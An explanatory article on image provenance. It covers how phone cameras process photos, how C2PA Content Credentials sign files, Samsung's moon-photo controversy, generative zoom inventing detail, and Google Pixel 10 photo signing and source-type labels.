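# Image provenance when phone cameras keep no unaltered original

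## How a phone makes a photograph, and how a file is signed

Image provenance is a record of where a picture file came from and what people or software have done to it since. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, publishes a technical standard for attaching this record to the file and signing it cryptographically. The signed record is called Content Credentials. Camera makers, software companies and news organisations have adopted the standard, mainly because image generators now produce pictures that can be mistaken for photographs.

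A record of changes to a photograph needs a starting point. For film, the negative served well enough. Most photographs now come from phones, which by default save no equivalent. In a process called computational photography, the phone combines several exposures, applies a long series of corrections, some of them made by learned models, and stores the finished picture. It discards the sensor readings unless the owner has switched on a special mode.

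Someone who asks whether a photo is real may want to know whether a camera made the file, whether anyone has changed it since, or whether it shows what was in front of the lens. A file that came from a camera and was never changed can still fail to show what was in front of the lens. To explain how, this section follows a picture from the shutter press to the saved file, then describes what a signature on that file covers.

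### From the shutter press to one merged frame

Phone cameras depend on software because their optics are small. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021), a survey from Google and York University, puts a typical phone sensor at about 5 by 4 millimetres, compared with 36 by 24 for a full-size digital SLR. The phone's aperture admits roughly a hundredth of the light, but its processor has roughly a hundred times the computing power. Less light means more noise, the random variation in brightness from pixel to pixel. Some of the noise comes from the electronics. The rest occurs because light arrives as separate photons, and no improvement in the sensor can remove that part.

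A phone camera's sensor is a grid of light detectors, each behind a red, green or blue filter, so each detector measures only one colour. The filters form a repeating mosaic called the Bayer pattern. The detectors' unprocessed brightness values are called sensor data, or raw data.

When the owner opens the camera app, the sensor starts recording frames into a ring buffer, a store of fixed size in which each new frame overwrites the oldest. Pressing the shutter sends the buffered frames for processing, so an ordinary phone photo uses light that reached the sensor before the press. Night modes collect their frames after the press, because a smooth viewfinder needs at least 15 frames a second, which limits each exposure to 66 milliseconds. Once the shutter is pressed, the phone can take longer exposures, some over 300 milliseconds. On a tripod, the exposures can total more than four minutes.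 In both cases the photo covers a period of time, but its metadata gives a single moment.

Typical pipelines use two to eight frames, according to *Neural Field Representations of Mobile Computational Photography* (2025), and a modern phone can run more than a dozen steps between sensor and screen. The software picks one frame near the shutter press as the base, aligns the others to it to correct for hand movement and motion in the scene, and then merges them.

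Merging frames reduces noise. Suppose a phone merges nine frames, slightly more than usual but convenient for taking a square root, and one pixel records a patch of grey wall whose true brightness is 100. If the random error in each reading has a standard deviation of 6, the nine readings might be 103, 94, 108, 99, 92, 106, 96, 98 and 110. Their mean is 100.7, which rounds to 101. The variances of independent errors add, so the mean of N readings has a standard deviation of σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of a single reading. Here that is 6/√9 = 2, a third of the noise in any single frame. None of the nine readings is 101, and across twelve million pixels the merged frame differs from each source frame almost everywhere, so it is not a copy of any of them.

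Plain averaging works only if nothing moves, which Delbracio and colleagues note is rare in real scenes. HDR+, which Google built into its Nexus and Pixel phones, divides the frames into tiles. Where a tile differs from its counterpart in the base frame by no more than noise would explain, the software blends the two. Where the difference is much larger, probably because something moved or the alignment failed, it relies mostly on the base tile. In a street photo, a wall may be the average of eight exposures while a cyclist passing it comes from one. If the alignment fails and the software doesn't detect it, the cyclist appears with a double edge.

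Merging gives the picture finer gradations of brightness and less noise than any single frame, and all of this added information comes from light that reached the sensor. It also discards the individual frames and the order of events within the burst, so no one can later tell from the merged picture whether a hand was moving up or down.

### From the merged frame to the saved file

The image signal processor (ISP) is the chip and software that turn sensor readings into a viewable picture. Before or alongside its other steps, it subtracts the small false signal that the sensor gives in total darkness, fills in defective pixels from their neighbours, and brightens the corners, where the lens delivers less light.

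The next step is demosaicing, in which software fills in missing colour values. Every pixel in the finished picture needs a red, a green and a blue value, but the sensor measured only one of them, so the software estimates the other two from the surrounding pixels. A 12-megapixel photo contains 36 million colour values, of which 24 million are estimates. The estimates are usually good because neighbouring points in a scene tend to resemble each other. They are worst in fine repeating textures such as cloth.

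Google's Super Res Zoom skips the usual demosaicing step and combines a burst of frames instead. Natural hand tremor shifts the image by a fraction of a pixel or so between frames, so a point in the scene that fell behind a red filter in one frame may fall behind a green one in the next. The phone can therefore measure some of the color values it would otherwise have to interpolate. The gain stops at a magnification of about two.

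White balance comes next in many designs. The software estimates the colour of the light falling on the scene, usually from the picture itself, and divides it out, so that white paper looks white under a yellow bulb and the picture loses the light's original tint.

Noise reduction replaces each pixel with a weighted average of others. The new value at pixel j is the sum of w_ij·y_i, where y_i are the noisy values and the weights w_ij add up to one. Older filters gave the most weight to nearby pixels. Later ones favour pixels whose surroundings look similar, which protects edges. All of them can smooth away faint real texture along with the noise. In 2021 neural networks already scored best at noise reduction, but Delbracio and colleagues thought they needed too much computation for most phones. That had changed by 2026, when *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (Masud,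 Punnappurath and colleagues, University of Toronto and Samsung) described AI modules at many stages of the ISP and their rising adoption in smartphones.

Tone mapping compresses a wide range of brightness into the range a screen can display. A phone sensor typically distinguishes 1,024 levels and a standard JPEG 256, so on average four sensor levels share one level in the file, and nobody can separate them again. A global tone curve never makes a brighter pixel darker than a dimmer one, but local tone mapping adjusts each region separately and can make a shadow lighter than a wall that was brighter in the scene.

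Makers also tune colour to taste, with help from experts known in the trade as "golden eyes", and may sell the same camera model with different settings in different regions. Cameras for Asia and South America often produce slightly more vivid colours than those for Europe and North America. Two cameras of the same model could therefore record the same scene in different colours.

Sharpening makes up for blur from the lens and from earlier processing steps. The classic method, unsharp masking, comes from the darkroom. Software blurs a copy of the picture, subtracts the copy from the picture to isolate the fine detail, and adds a fraction of that detail back. The result is u + κ(u − Gu), where u is the picture, Gu the blurred copy and κ the strength. This exaggerates contrast at edges the sensor recorded. Undoing the blur itself is harder because infinitely many combinations of sharp scene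 and blur would give the same blurry picture, so the software needs assumptions about what photographs usually look like to choose between them.

That problem is most severe in digital zoom. The phone crops the picture and enlarges the crop, which means filling in pixels for which it has no readings. Simple interpolation gives a soft result. Learned upscaling gives a crisp one, but how far the crisp detail can be trusted depends on how engineers trained the model. Masud and colleagues explain that a model trained with a reconstruction loss, which penalizes departures from the true pixels, tends to blur. One trained with perceptual or generative losses, which reward output that looks like a real photo, tends to produce sharp texture that may not have been there. Researchers call this invented detail "hallucinated content", and phone cameras are most prone to it in digital zoom and low-light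 shots. It enters mostly in the last stages of processing, because the early stages aim to recover the signal and the later ones aim to make it look good.

Last, the phone compresses the picture, usually into JPEG or HEIC, discarding detail that the eye would hardly notice, and saves the time, the exposure settings and perhaps the location with it. The camera app keeps this processed photo by default. Apple's Live Photos and Android's Motion Photos also keep about three seconds of frames around the press, but they do not preserve the raw sensor data. *Neural Field Representations of Mobile Computational Photography* relied on a purpose-built recording tool because no ordinary app could be found that would supply the continuous bursts of raw frames it required.

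### What a phone's "raw" file holds

Many phones offer a raw mode, but the file it produces is often not an unaltered original. On iPhones, "raw" covers two formats. Bayer RAW, which Apple opened to apps in iOS 10, stores the sensor's mosaic of one-colour readings. Apple ProRAW, introduced with the iPhone 12 Pro, stores pixels that have already been demosaiced and, "depending on the scene," come from several fused exposures, according to Apple's developer talk *Capture and process ProRAW images* (2021). The file keeps 12 bits per colour and leaves tone, sharpness and white balance adjustable later. It may also contain masks that mark out people, skin and sky.

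A ProRAW file may hold one exposure or several, depending on the picture, but it has always been processed to some degree. The Library of Congress, on its *Sustainability of Digital Formats* site, which catalogues file types for archivists, concludes that ProRAW is "technically not a RAW file" because the demosaicing has already happened.

A file can have the mosaic layout of untouched sensor data and still be the average of a burst. HDR+ merges its frames before demosaicing, and the result is still a Bayer mosaic, less noisy than any the sensor produced.

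### Three things called "the original"

The "original" of a phone photo may mean the sensor data, the first file saved, or the scene as a witness saw it. American evidence law has its own definition.

The sensor data comes closest to a negative, but a burst has several frames of it, and nobody can look at it directly. Apple (2026), introducing a system that signs pixel values at the sensor, notes that the signed values still need demosaicing and lens correction before there is a picture to view. The same sensor data can also produce different pictures. Apple's *Enhance RAW image processing with Core Image* (2026), another developer talk, shows one very noisy Canon raw file, a shot of a box of crayons, developed with two versions of Apple's software. The older version recovers the colours passably. The new one, which uses a single learned model to handle demosaicing and noise together, gives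 clear colours and even the glints on the wax.

*A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) models the raw image as x = s(x₀ + ε), where x₀ is a perfect noise-free measurement, ε is the noise and s is a scaling. The finished photo is y = F(x), where F is the whole pipeline. Engineers would like to judge F by comparing y with F(x₀), but x₀ is not available in practice, so the framework is designed to estimate the damage without it.

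Most phone owners use "the original" to mean the first file saved. This definition is practical because anyone can open that file and an exact copy of it is just as good. But the file is the product of every step described above.

A phone's picture can also differ from the scene as a witness saw it. In dim light people see little colour, but night modes aim for colourful, clean pictures, and Delbracio and colleagues say the goal is often not to capture exactly what people see. The opposite failure happened during the California wildfires of 2020, when smoke turned the sky dark orange. Nearly all cameras, tuned for normal conditions and pleasing results, failed to record how the sky looked. A witness could therefore have been right that a phone's picture was wrong, even though nobody had edited the file.

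### Hashes and signatures

Cryptographic signing applies to the first file saved, or to any other data someone chooses to sign, and it starts with a hash. A hash function computes a short string of fixed length from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common one, gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, in a way that looks random. Nobody knows a practical way to build two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can stand in for the file.

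A hash alone offers little protection, since a forger can alter the picture and compute a new hash. A digital signature addresses this with a pair of linked keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer publishes. Signing software combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the hash. If somebody changes the grey-wall pixel from 101 to 102, the new file's hash no longer matches the signature, and the forger can't make a new signature without the private key.

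A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since it was signed with a particular key. It doesn't show whether the picture is true or who owns the key. A certificate identifies the owner: in it, a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to a given company or product. Web browsers use the same type of certificate, X.509, to recognise a bank's site, but C2PA keeps its own list of authorities. If a key leaks, or an attacker makes a device sign the wrong thing, the resulting signatures look the same as legitimate ones.

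Hashes are also unforgiving. Resaving a photo at slightly lower quality breaks the match just as thoroughly as pasting in a new face.

### The parts of a Content Credential

A Content Credential is technically called a C2PA manifest, and C2PA's specification, *Content Credentials*, defines its parts. Assertions are statements about the file, such as what made it, when, with which device, and what edits followed. The claim lists the assertions, and the claim signature is a digital signature over the claim.

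Every manifest must contain two kinds of assertion, as C2PA (2025) explains in a white paper answering its critics. One lists actions, such as "created" or "edited". For a new photo, it can include the digital source type, which describes how the picture was made. The type for photos like those described above is "computational capture". The other assertion is the hard binding, a cryptographic hash of all or part of the picture file, which ties the manifest to that file only. If someone changes a pixel, the picture no longer matches the hard binding. A changed assertion no longer matches the claim, and a changed claim no longer matches the signature.

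C2PA gives the example of a photographer with a compatible camera or phone. The device records a thumbnail, the hashes and facts about itself, lists them in a claim, signs the claim and embeds the manifest in the JPEG. In this example, the manifest covers earlier steps, including the burst and the merge, only as far as the device describes them.

A manifest can expire when its certificate does. To prevent this, the device can get a time-stamp from an independent service to show that the manifest existed at a given moment. The signature can then still be checked after the certificate expires. A phone without a connection can add the time-stamp later, provided its certificate has not expired by then. If a program strips the manifest from the file, a soft binding may help to find a stored copy. A soft binding is an invisible watermark in the picture or a fingerprint computed from its content.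 It survives changes that would break a hash, but it is less exact.

Editing a signed photo produces a new manifest. In an example from C2PA's implementation guidance, a newspaper's media editor opens a signed photo, crops it and darkens the edges. The edited file gets its own manifest, which lists both operations and identifies the earlier photo as its parent. C2PA calls such earlier material an ingredient. The newspaper's software checks the photographer's manifest when it imports the photo and stores the result in the new manifest.

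Only the latest manifest has a hard binding that matches the file a reader has. The photographer's hash belongs to the uncropped photo, so a reader who has only the cropped version cannot recompute it and must trust that the newspaper's software accurately recorded the link between the two pictures. C2PA also allows gaps in a file's history. If someone edits a photo with a tool that ignores credentials, another tool can attach new credentials afterwards, and readers then have to trust that last signer.

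### Signing beforehand and inspecting afterwards

Inspection, by contrast, starts with a file that has no history. An examiner or a trained classifier looks for signs of how the file was made. Camera pipelines, editing programs and image generators all leave statistical traces. One trace, the sensor fingerprint, is a fixed pattern of small differences between pixels that can link a photo to a single device. Korus and Memon (2019), in *Neural Imaging Pipelines*, contrast this passive analysis with protection by signatures or watermarks. They write that signing performs better but has to be built into the camera, which manufacturers had little incentive to do at the time. Inspection can be used on any picture, including those taken before credentials existed, but websites routinely resize and recompress images, which removes much of the evidence.

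Computational photography further weakens forensic analysis, because many forensic methods assume a standard image-processing pipeline. Korus and Memon warned that phone photos would "cease to resemble the original signals" from the sensor, but saw the same technology as a possible remedy. They trained a neural network that replaces the whole pipeline and, as it develops the picture, leaves traces that survive online distribution. Accuracy at detecting later manipulation rose from about 45 per cent to over 90 per cent, with only minor distortion in most cases. This is a laboratory result, and the method requires the camera maker's cooperation, as signing does.

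Inspection gives a verdict on every file, with some rate of error. A missing credential, however, proves nothing, since most genuine photos have none. C2PA presents credentials as a complement to detection and fact-checking.

Neither file signatures nor checks for tampering were designed for changes made inside the camera. Masud and colleagues show a number plate on which a generative zoom model has turned an R into an A and an M into an N. The wrong letters are already in the first file saved, so a signature made at that point would cover them along with the rest of the picture, and an examiner looking for later tampering would find none.

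## Samsung: zoom and night modes that add detail the sensor did not record

In March 2023 an argument over photographs of the moon brought invented detail to wide public notice. Samsung had introduced 100x "Space Zoom" with its Galaxy S20 Ultra phone in 2020 and promoted its phones' moon pictures, which looked sharper than such a small lens should allow. In 2021 the website SamMobile alleged that the phones overlaid texture from better pictures of the moon, as Android Authority recalled in *Samsung in hot soup over 'fake' moon shots* (2023). Investigators that year tried to trigger the effect with a clove of garlic and a table tennis ball on a black background, and failed, according to TechHQ's *Another moon conspiracy*. Their test showed only that the phone did not identify either object as the moon.

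### The blurred moon

MacRumors' *Samsung 'Fake' Moon Shots Controversy Puts Computational Photography in the Spotlight* (2023) describes a test that a Reddit user called ibreakphotos posted on 10 March 2023. The user downloaded a sharp picture of the moon, shrank it to 170 by 170 pixels, clipped the highlights so that the brightest areas became flat white, and blurred the result. If the moon filled that frame, each pixel covered about 20 kilometres of lunar surface. The user then photographed the picture on a monitor from a distance with a Galaxy phone. The phone's photo had considerably more detail than the picture on the monitor.

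Software can partly reverse a blur, but it cannot reverse the shrinking and clipping, because many different originals would give the same small picture. Merging frames would not help, since every frame showed the same smudged disc. The software must have added the extra detail, which appeared in a camera file that nobody had edited.

This was one person's test, and Daring Fireball (2023) noted that the user had not said which phone model it was. The test also could not show whether the phone pasted a stored picture over the disc or used a learned model to draw new texture. In a follow-up, the user put two blurred moons side by side, and only one gained detail, according to HotHardware's *Are Samsung's Space Zoom Moon Shots Fake?*. Ordinary sharpening would have affected both alike, so the phone probably applied a special step to the one it had classified as the moon.

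Samsung denied the first explanation. In a 14 March statement, which PetaPixel added to *Samsung Accused of Faking Zoomed Photos of the Moon with AI* (2023), the company said its phones do "not apply any image overlaying to the photo". Samsung (2023) published a longer account the next day. At 25x zoom or higher, a feature called Scene Optimizer checks whether the picture contains the moon. The phone merges more than ten frames, and then a deep-learning "detail enhancement engine" removes the remaining noise and enhances detail further. Owners can switch Scene Optimizer off.

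Samsung said it built the recognition step from images of the moon's phases, but did not say what it trained the enhancement step on, which is where the extra detail would have come from. It also promised to reduce confusion between photographing the real moon and photographing a picture of it. That change would stop the monitor test from revealing added detail, without changing how the phone treats the real moon. A Samsung support page updated in April 2024 still described the same process.

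The same side of the moon always faces Earth, so a model that has learned its surface can add craters that really exist. The resulting photo may show the moon more accurately than the sensor data did, but the added craters are evidence of how the moon generally looks, not how it looked that evening. Few other subjects are so predictable. In the same week, another Reddit user posted a zoomed photo of a distant building whose windows had turned into shapes like Korean or Chinese characters. PetaPixel could not establish which camera modes were on.

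### Why some models blur and others invent

Suppose a phone zooms in on a number plate, and the blurred sensor data make a letter 60 per cent likely to be R and 40 per cent likely to be A. Take one pixel that is black (0) in an R and white (255) in an A. If a model is trained to minimise the squared difference from the true pixel, its best output on average is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 255 = 102, a grey that belongs to neither letter. The same averaging across the plate produces a smear, from which a viewer can at least tell that the letter is in doubt.

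A generative loss penalises the smear. *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network* (2016) used one such method, adversarial training, to enlarge pictures. One network enlarges the picture, a second learns to distinguish the first's output from real photographs, and the first learns to produce pictures that the second misclassifies. Real plates don't have smeared letters, so the first network learns to produce a clear R or A. A perceptual loss also discourages smearing. It compares the features that an image-recognition network extracts from two pictures, which rewards the right kind of texture more than the right pixels.

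Choosing a letter gives a larger average squared error than answering grey. The grey answer has an average squared error of 0.24 × 255², or 15,606. A model must answer R 60 per cent of the time and A 40 per cent if its plates are to look like real ones as a group. It will then be wrong 48 per cent of the time, with an average squared error of 31,212, twice that of the grey answer.

Engineers usually report this error as a peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels (dB):

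PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

Here MSE is the mean squared error over all pixels, and 255 is the largest value a pixel can take. A higher score is better. A typical error of 10 brightness levels gives about 28 dB, and doubling the MSE lowers the score by 3 dB.

Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that accuracy and a natural look conflict for any measure of accuracy. They define a natural look by how well the best possible observer could tell an algorithm's output from real photographs. By that definition, an algorithm that ignored its input and returned random real photos would look perfectly natural. When accuracy is measured by squared error, perfect realism can be achieved with at most 3 dB more error, the same amount as in the number-plate example.

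*Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives the lowest squared error possible at a given level of realism as D = D* + (P* − P)², a result it credits to Freirich and colleagues. D* is the lowest possible error at any level of realism, P* is the distance between the most accurate model's output and real photographs, and P is the distance the engineer will accept. Going halfway to perfect realism therefore adds only a quarter of the error that perfect realism would add. An engineer can make images much sharper with a small loss of PSNR, but the added error may alter a letter in the photograph. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) proves that perfect realism at least doubles the uncertainty that the lost data make unavoidable.

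A model that is cautious about inventing detail can still be unfaithful, though. Blau and Michaeli also tested a rule that always picks the most likely image, using noisy images of handwritten digits mixed with some blank ones. As the noise increased, the rule returned more blanks, so digits disappeared.

*Hallucination Score* (2025), from Samsung's AI centre in Toronto and the University of Waterloo, measured how much detail zoom models invent. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate enlarged pictures from 1 (severe invention) to 5 (little or none). GPT-4o's ratings differed from the average human score no more than individual people's did. Plain interpolation, which adds no detail, scored 4.67, and two generative models scored 2.99 and 2.54. The order reversed on a standard measure of visual quality. The paper concludes that phone makers cannot yet trust generative models for digital zoom, although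 Google has since put generative zoom in its Pixel 10 Pro phones.

The rating requires the true high-resolution picture for comparison, and nobody has one for an actual phone photo. It also does not penalize invented texture that a viewer would not notice. That makes sense for judging picture quality, but a lawyer or an editor may care about exactly that texture. Detecting invented content without a reference remains unsolved. *HalluGen* (2025) explains that researchers need labelled examples to study such content, but the experts who would label them often disagree.

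### What changes in a picture

The number plate shown by Masud and colleagues has an altered R and M, and an 8 that resembles a B. In their other examples, generative zoom changes the direction of a person's gaze and the shape of the mouth and teeth, and turns a brown eye green in another portrait. They also show a photo taken in poor light with a QR code that a phone can scan. After a model brightens the photo and makes it more attractive, the code no longer works.

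In one example, the researchers photographed a line of text from far away, and the zoom model turned "mail" into "mall". A second photo, taken from closer, confirmed that the word was "mail". A phone owner would not normally have a second photo to check against.

The examples cannot show how often this happens on phones. Masud and colleagues picked some of them by hand, and the measured experiments use public research models because camera makers do not publish the intermediate pictures from their pipelines. The researchers say most invented detail, such as crisper edges, is harmless, but they warn that someone could use a photo showing the wrong license plate number as evidence against the owner of the car that has that number.

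### A mask of doubtful pixels

Samsung researchers have proposed two remedies, both of which store extra data with the photo at capture. *Advocating Pixel-level Authentication of Camera-captured Images* (Punnappurath, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposes an "authenticity mask", a map with one bit per pixel that marks where the camera may have invented content. Viewing software could lay the map over the photo.

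If the camera's engineers bought the model and cannot retrain it, the camera makes the mask by comparing the picture before and after the model runs. It fits a smooth formula that converts the old colours into the new ones. The formula can reproduce an overall change in brightness or colour, but not added detail such as clouds. The camera applies the formula to the picture from before the model ran, subtracts the result from the model's output and flags every pixel where the difference exceeds a threshold. In a test, an exposure-correction model filled an overexposed, blank sky with cloud-like shapes, and the mask flagged them.

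If engineers can retrain the model, they first train it with a reconstruction loss, keep a copy, and then continue training with a generative loss. The camera runs both versions, and the mask marks where their outputs differ. The researchers tested this on Real-ESRGAN, a public model that enlarges pictures. The generative version changed a Korean character and made a 9 and a 6 look like zeros, and the mask covered all three. Where several steps in a pipeline may invent detail, the camera combines their masks.

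For a 12-megapixel photo of 2 to 4 MB, a full-resolution mask takes 150 to 300 KB, and a half-resolution one takes 64 to 96 KB. Punnappurath and colleagues support the idea with example pictures but give no error rates. A low threshold flags harmless texture across the whole photo, while a high one may miss a faint stroke that turns one letter into another. A reader can see from the mask that a digit is doubtful, but not what the digit looked like before. Raw files would not always solve this, because if a phone merges its burst with a generative model, even the merged raw file may contain invented detail.

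### A network that recovers the earlier picture

Masud and colleagues wanted to show readers the picture as it was before the generative step. The camera has both the earlier picture and the final photo at capture, but saving both would add a second photo to every file. Their method instead stores a small neural network that can compute the earlier picture from the saved photo.

The network has two parts. An encoder, Φ, trained in advance and then fixed, turns the saved photo into 64 numbers for each pixel. A decoder, Θ, takes those numbers and the pixel's position p, and estimates what the generative step added. Subtracting that estimate gives the recovered picture:

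x̂ = y − Θ(p, Φ(y))

For each new photo, the camera adjusts the decoder over 1,000 rounds, comparing x̂ with the real x in each one. It then saves the encoder (127 KB) and the decoder (53 KB) in the photo's metadata, so anyone with the file can later run them without the camera. Masud and colleagues argue that the recovery itself does not risk inventing anything, because the training uses only squared error.

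The researchers tested the method on three tasks and compared it with a far larger network (64 MB) that estimated the earlier picture from the saved photo alone.

| Task and dataset | Model that added detail | Picture to recover | Guess from the photo alone | With the stored network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom on natural photos (DIV2K) | Real-ESRGAN | Output of the same model before adversarial training | 32.25 dB | 32.96 dB |
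| Zoom on computer-made text (MARCONet) | MARCONet | Small text image, enlarged by interpolation | 27.22 dB | 31.26 dB |
| Brightening dark photos (LOL) | AutoDIR | The dark photo | 23.04 dB | 36.34 dB |

The three scores in the last column correspond to typical errors of about 6, 7 and 4 brightness levels out of 255. The stored network helps most with dark photos, because a brightened photo gives no clue to how dark the earlier one was. The score for dark photos slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because PSNR measures errors against the full range of 255, but a dark photo's pixels occupy only the bottom of that range. When a viewer brightens the recovered photo to see it, the errors grow too.

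### How authentic the recovered picture is

Masud and colleagues call the recovered picture "authentic", but in their natural-photo experiment the target picture is itself the output of a neural network. They shrank each DIV2K photo fourfold on each side and enlarged it again with the reconstruction-trained version of Real-ESRGAN, which had one pixel to work from for every sixteen it produced. The 32.96 dB figure measures closeness to that output, not to the full-size photos in the dataset. The experiment is a fair test of whether the method can undo one processing step, but it does not test whether the earlier picture was right. Even a model trained to avoid inventing detail can blur a letter beyond reading or remove a faint mark. The other two targets are closer to measurements, though the dark photos had also been through a camera's ordinary processing.

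An average score can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose a number plate fills 1 per cent of a photo, and the recovery is off by 40 levels there and by 4 everywhere else. The mean squared error is 0.01 × 1,600 + 0.99 × 16 = 31.84, which gives 33.1 dB, slightly better than the published score for natural photos. Masud and colleagues show altered letters that their method restored, but do not report how many it restored and how many it missed.

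The method needs x at the moment of capture, so only the camera's maker can provide it, and it doesn't work on existing photos. The 1,000 rounds took about three seconds on a V100, a powerful graphics processor, and the researchers did not run them on a phone.

The method also does not protect the stored network. Someone who wanted to discredit a genuine photo could replace the network in its metadata with one trained to produce a false "earlier" picture. Masud and colleagues mention encryption and steganography, which hides data inside the picture, as possible defences, but did not study either. If the camera signed the photo and the network together, a reader could detect the swap.

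## Google Pixel 10: signing the processed photo

Google's Pixel 10 phones, announced in August 2025, sign every JPEG that their built-in camera app saves. Google's *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) describes the design. A few professional cameras, including Leica's M11-P, already attached Content Credentials, but Google sells far more phones than Leica sells cameras, as the software developer Tim Bray (2025) pointed out in *C2PA Investigations*. The Pixel signs after it has merged and processed the burst of frames, so the signature protects the finished picture and not the sensor data. A reader learns about the processing only from a label inside the credential.

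### A new key for every photo

Before the owner takes a photo, the Titan M2, a security chip in the phone, generates the signing keys and stores the private ones. The chip has a certification under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, for strong resistance to attempts to extract or alter its keys.

Each public key then needs a certificate. Google runs the certificate authority, which has to avoid certifying keys that somebody generated on a laptop. It relies on Android Key Attestation, a report on the phone's condition that the phone's secure hardware makes hard to forge. The authority can use this report to check that the phone is real, that it started up securely into a version of Android certified by Google, and how recently it received security patches. It can also check which app asked for the key and that the chip generated it internally. A modified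 copy of the camera app should fail this check, because its developer's signature would not match the registered one.

The authority checks the phone but not its owner. The request involves no user account, and Lynch and Hanna say the authority does not log IP addresses that could identify someone.

The phone uses each key and certificate for only one photo. If it reused a key, anyone could compare the public keys in two credentials and learn that the same phone had signed both. Someone who posted holiday pictures under her own name and protest pictures anonymously could be identified that way. The drawback is that nobody, including Google, can use the credentials to show that two photos came from the same phone. The Pixel's credential identifies the device only as "Pixel camera", according to Bray's slides. By contrast, Bray found the camera's serial number among 29 camera settings in a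 Leica M11-P credential, and thought it could be useful evidence of origin or a "potentially lethal privacy risk".

When the owner takes a photo, the phone processes the burst, saves the finished JPEG and signs its manifest with a key it has not used before.

The phone also makes its own time-stamp instead of requesting one from an online service. The owner cannot reset its clock, which sits in a secure part of the main processor. The clock synchronises whenever the phone is online and keeps running offline as long as the phone stays switched on. A phone that restarts with no signal would presumably have no trusted time until it reconnects. The design does prevent the error in the Leica photo from Bray's talk, which had a validly signed but wrong date because the photographer had not set the camera's clock.

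In September 2025 Bray reported that Pixel 10 credentials had been invalid until a few days earlier, that his software listed the phone's time-stamp as "untrusted", and that Adobe's Lightroom and Photoshop could not yet handle the files. Google also warns in its Google Photos help pages that credentials "aren't always signed or maintained" offline.

Android Authority's *It's surprisingly easy to remove Google's digital AI watermark* (2025) tested the photo credentials on a Pixel 10 Pro. When the reviewer copied the credential from an unedited photo into an AI-edited one, Google Photos reported the media information as "missing, modified, or unrecognized" because the hash in the credential didn't match the edited pixels. One command in a free metadata program removed the credential but left the date, time and camera model in place. The reviewer suggested treating a Pixel 10 photo without a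 credential as suspicious. That works only if the viewer already knows the photo came from a Pixel 10, because anyone can type a camera model into ordinary metadata.

### What Assurance Level 2 requires

C2PA runs a conformance programme that checks products against its specification and publicly lists those that pass. Applicants sign a legal agreement and document how their product generates and stores keys and resists abuse. The programme has two assurance levels. According to *C2PA conformance program*, a page from the Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, the level indicates how confident a reader can be that the claims a product signs reflect its intended behaviour.

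Level 2 gives makers less freedom than Level 1. It requires secure hardware for the keys and evidence from the running device, not just a maker's written description. The Pixel meets these requirements with its security chip and attestation reports. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*, it was the first device to reach Level 2. In September 2025, Lynch and Hanna wrote that Android apps were the only mobile apps that could reach that level.

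The certificate authority writes the level into each signing certificate, where software can read it. A phone's level may be lower than the highest its model can reach, so a phone that has missed security updates might get a lower level than an up-to-date phone of the same model.

The promise of "intended behaviour" is narrow, because a phone that runs a generative model on a distant bird and signs the result is behaving as intended if Google designed it to do that. Level 2 makes it harder for an outsider to get a signature on a false photo, but it sets no standard for how closely a genuine photo must match the scene. Even the narrow promise depends on the app and the operating system being sound, as Lynch and Hanna acknowledge. In 2026, Android phones produced valid credentials for forged photos, as the next section describes.

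### The vocabulary of source types

The Pixel describes each photo with a digital source type from a list maintained by IPTC, the press standards body. Until September 2024, the list had only one value for a picture straight from a digital camera, "digital capture". That month IPTC added "computational capture" for pictures that software merges from several frames. IPTC said it wanted to distinguish these from pictures that a person had told an AI to make or edit.

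The table compares the definitions in IPTC's *Digital Source Type* with those in C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content*, a guidance paper from July 2026.

| Source type | IPTC's definition, in short | C2PA's July 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Digital capture | A digital camera or recorder captures something in real life | Not listed |
| Computational capture | A device captures several frames from real life and merges them automatically, with signal processing or non-generative AI | Not listed |
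| Algorithmically altered | Software sharpens, reduces noise or makes similar changes at a person's instruction, leaving the main content alone | Not listed |
| Composite of captured elements | Someone or something combines several elements, all captures of real life | Not listed |
| Human-edited | People correct or enhance the media with non-generative tools | The value for human work |
| Edited using generative AI | A generative model adds to, corrects or enhances the media | The same, with a photo combined with generated imagery as the example |
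| Composite including generative AI | Several elements, at least one from generative AI | The same |
| Created using generative AI | An AI model trained on captured content creates the media | A model creates everything, with no existing media as its main input |

C2PA's paper has "non-synthetic" in its title, but it concentrates on generative AI and lists no metadata value for an unedited photograph. Its advice on AI-enhanced photos is inconsistent. Its list of values gives them "edited using generative AI", but its worked example of an enhancement carries the value for media made entirely by AI. Perhaps the value in the example describes only what the model contributed. Software that reads it without that context could report an enhanced photograph as synthetic.

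"Edited using generative AI" also changed its meaning in September 2024. IPTC's *Composite with trained algorithmic media* (2023) defined the same code, under its old name, as the compositing of AI-generated media with other media. That definition fits a photo with a generated sky pasted in, but hardly fits one that a model has redrawn throughout. The new definition includes enhancement, which is the important change for cameras with a built-in generative model.

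### Three photos and their labels

An ordinary photo of a grey wall, merged from nine frames, closely fits IPTC's definition of computational capture. IPTC reports that Google gives this value to photos from the Pixel 10's camera, but only in the C2PA manifest and not in the ordinary metadata, so only C2PA tools can read it. In Google Photos, the owner sees "Media captured with a camera" in the "About" panel, without the word "computational".

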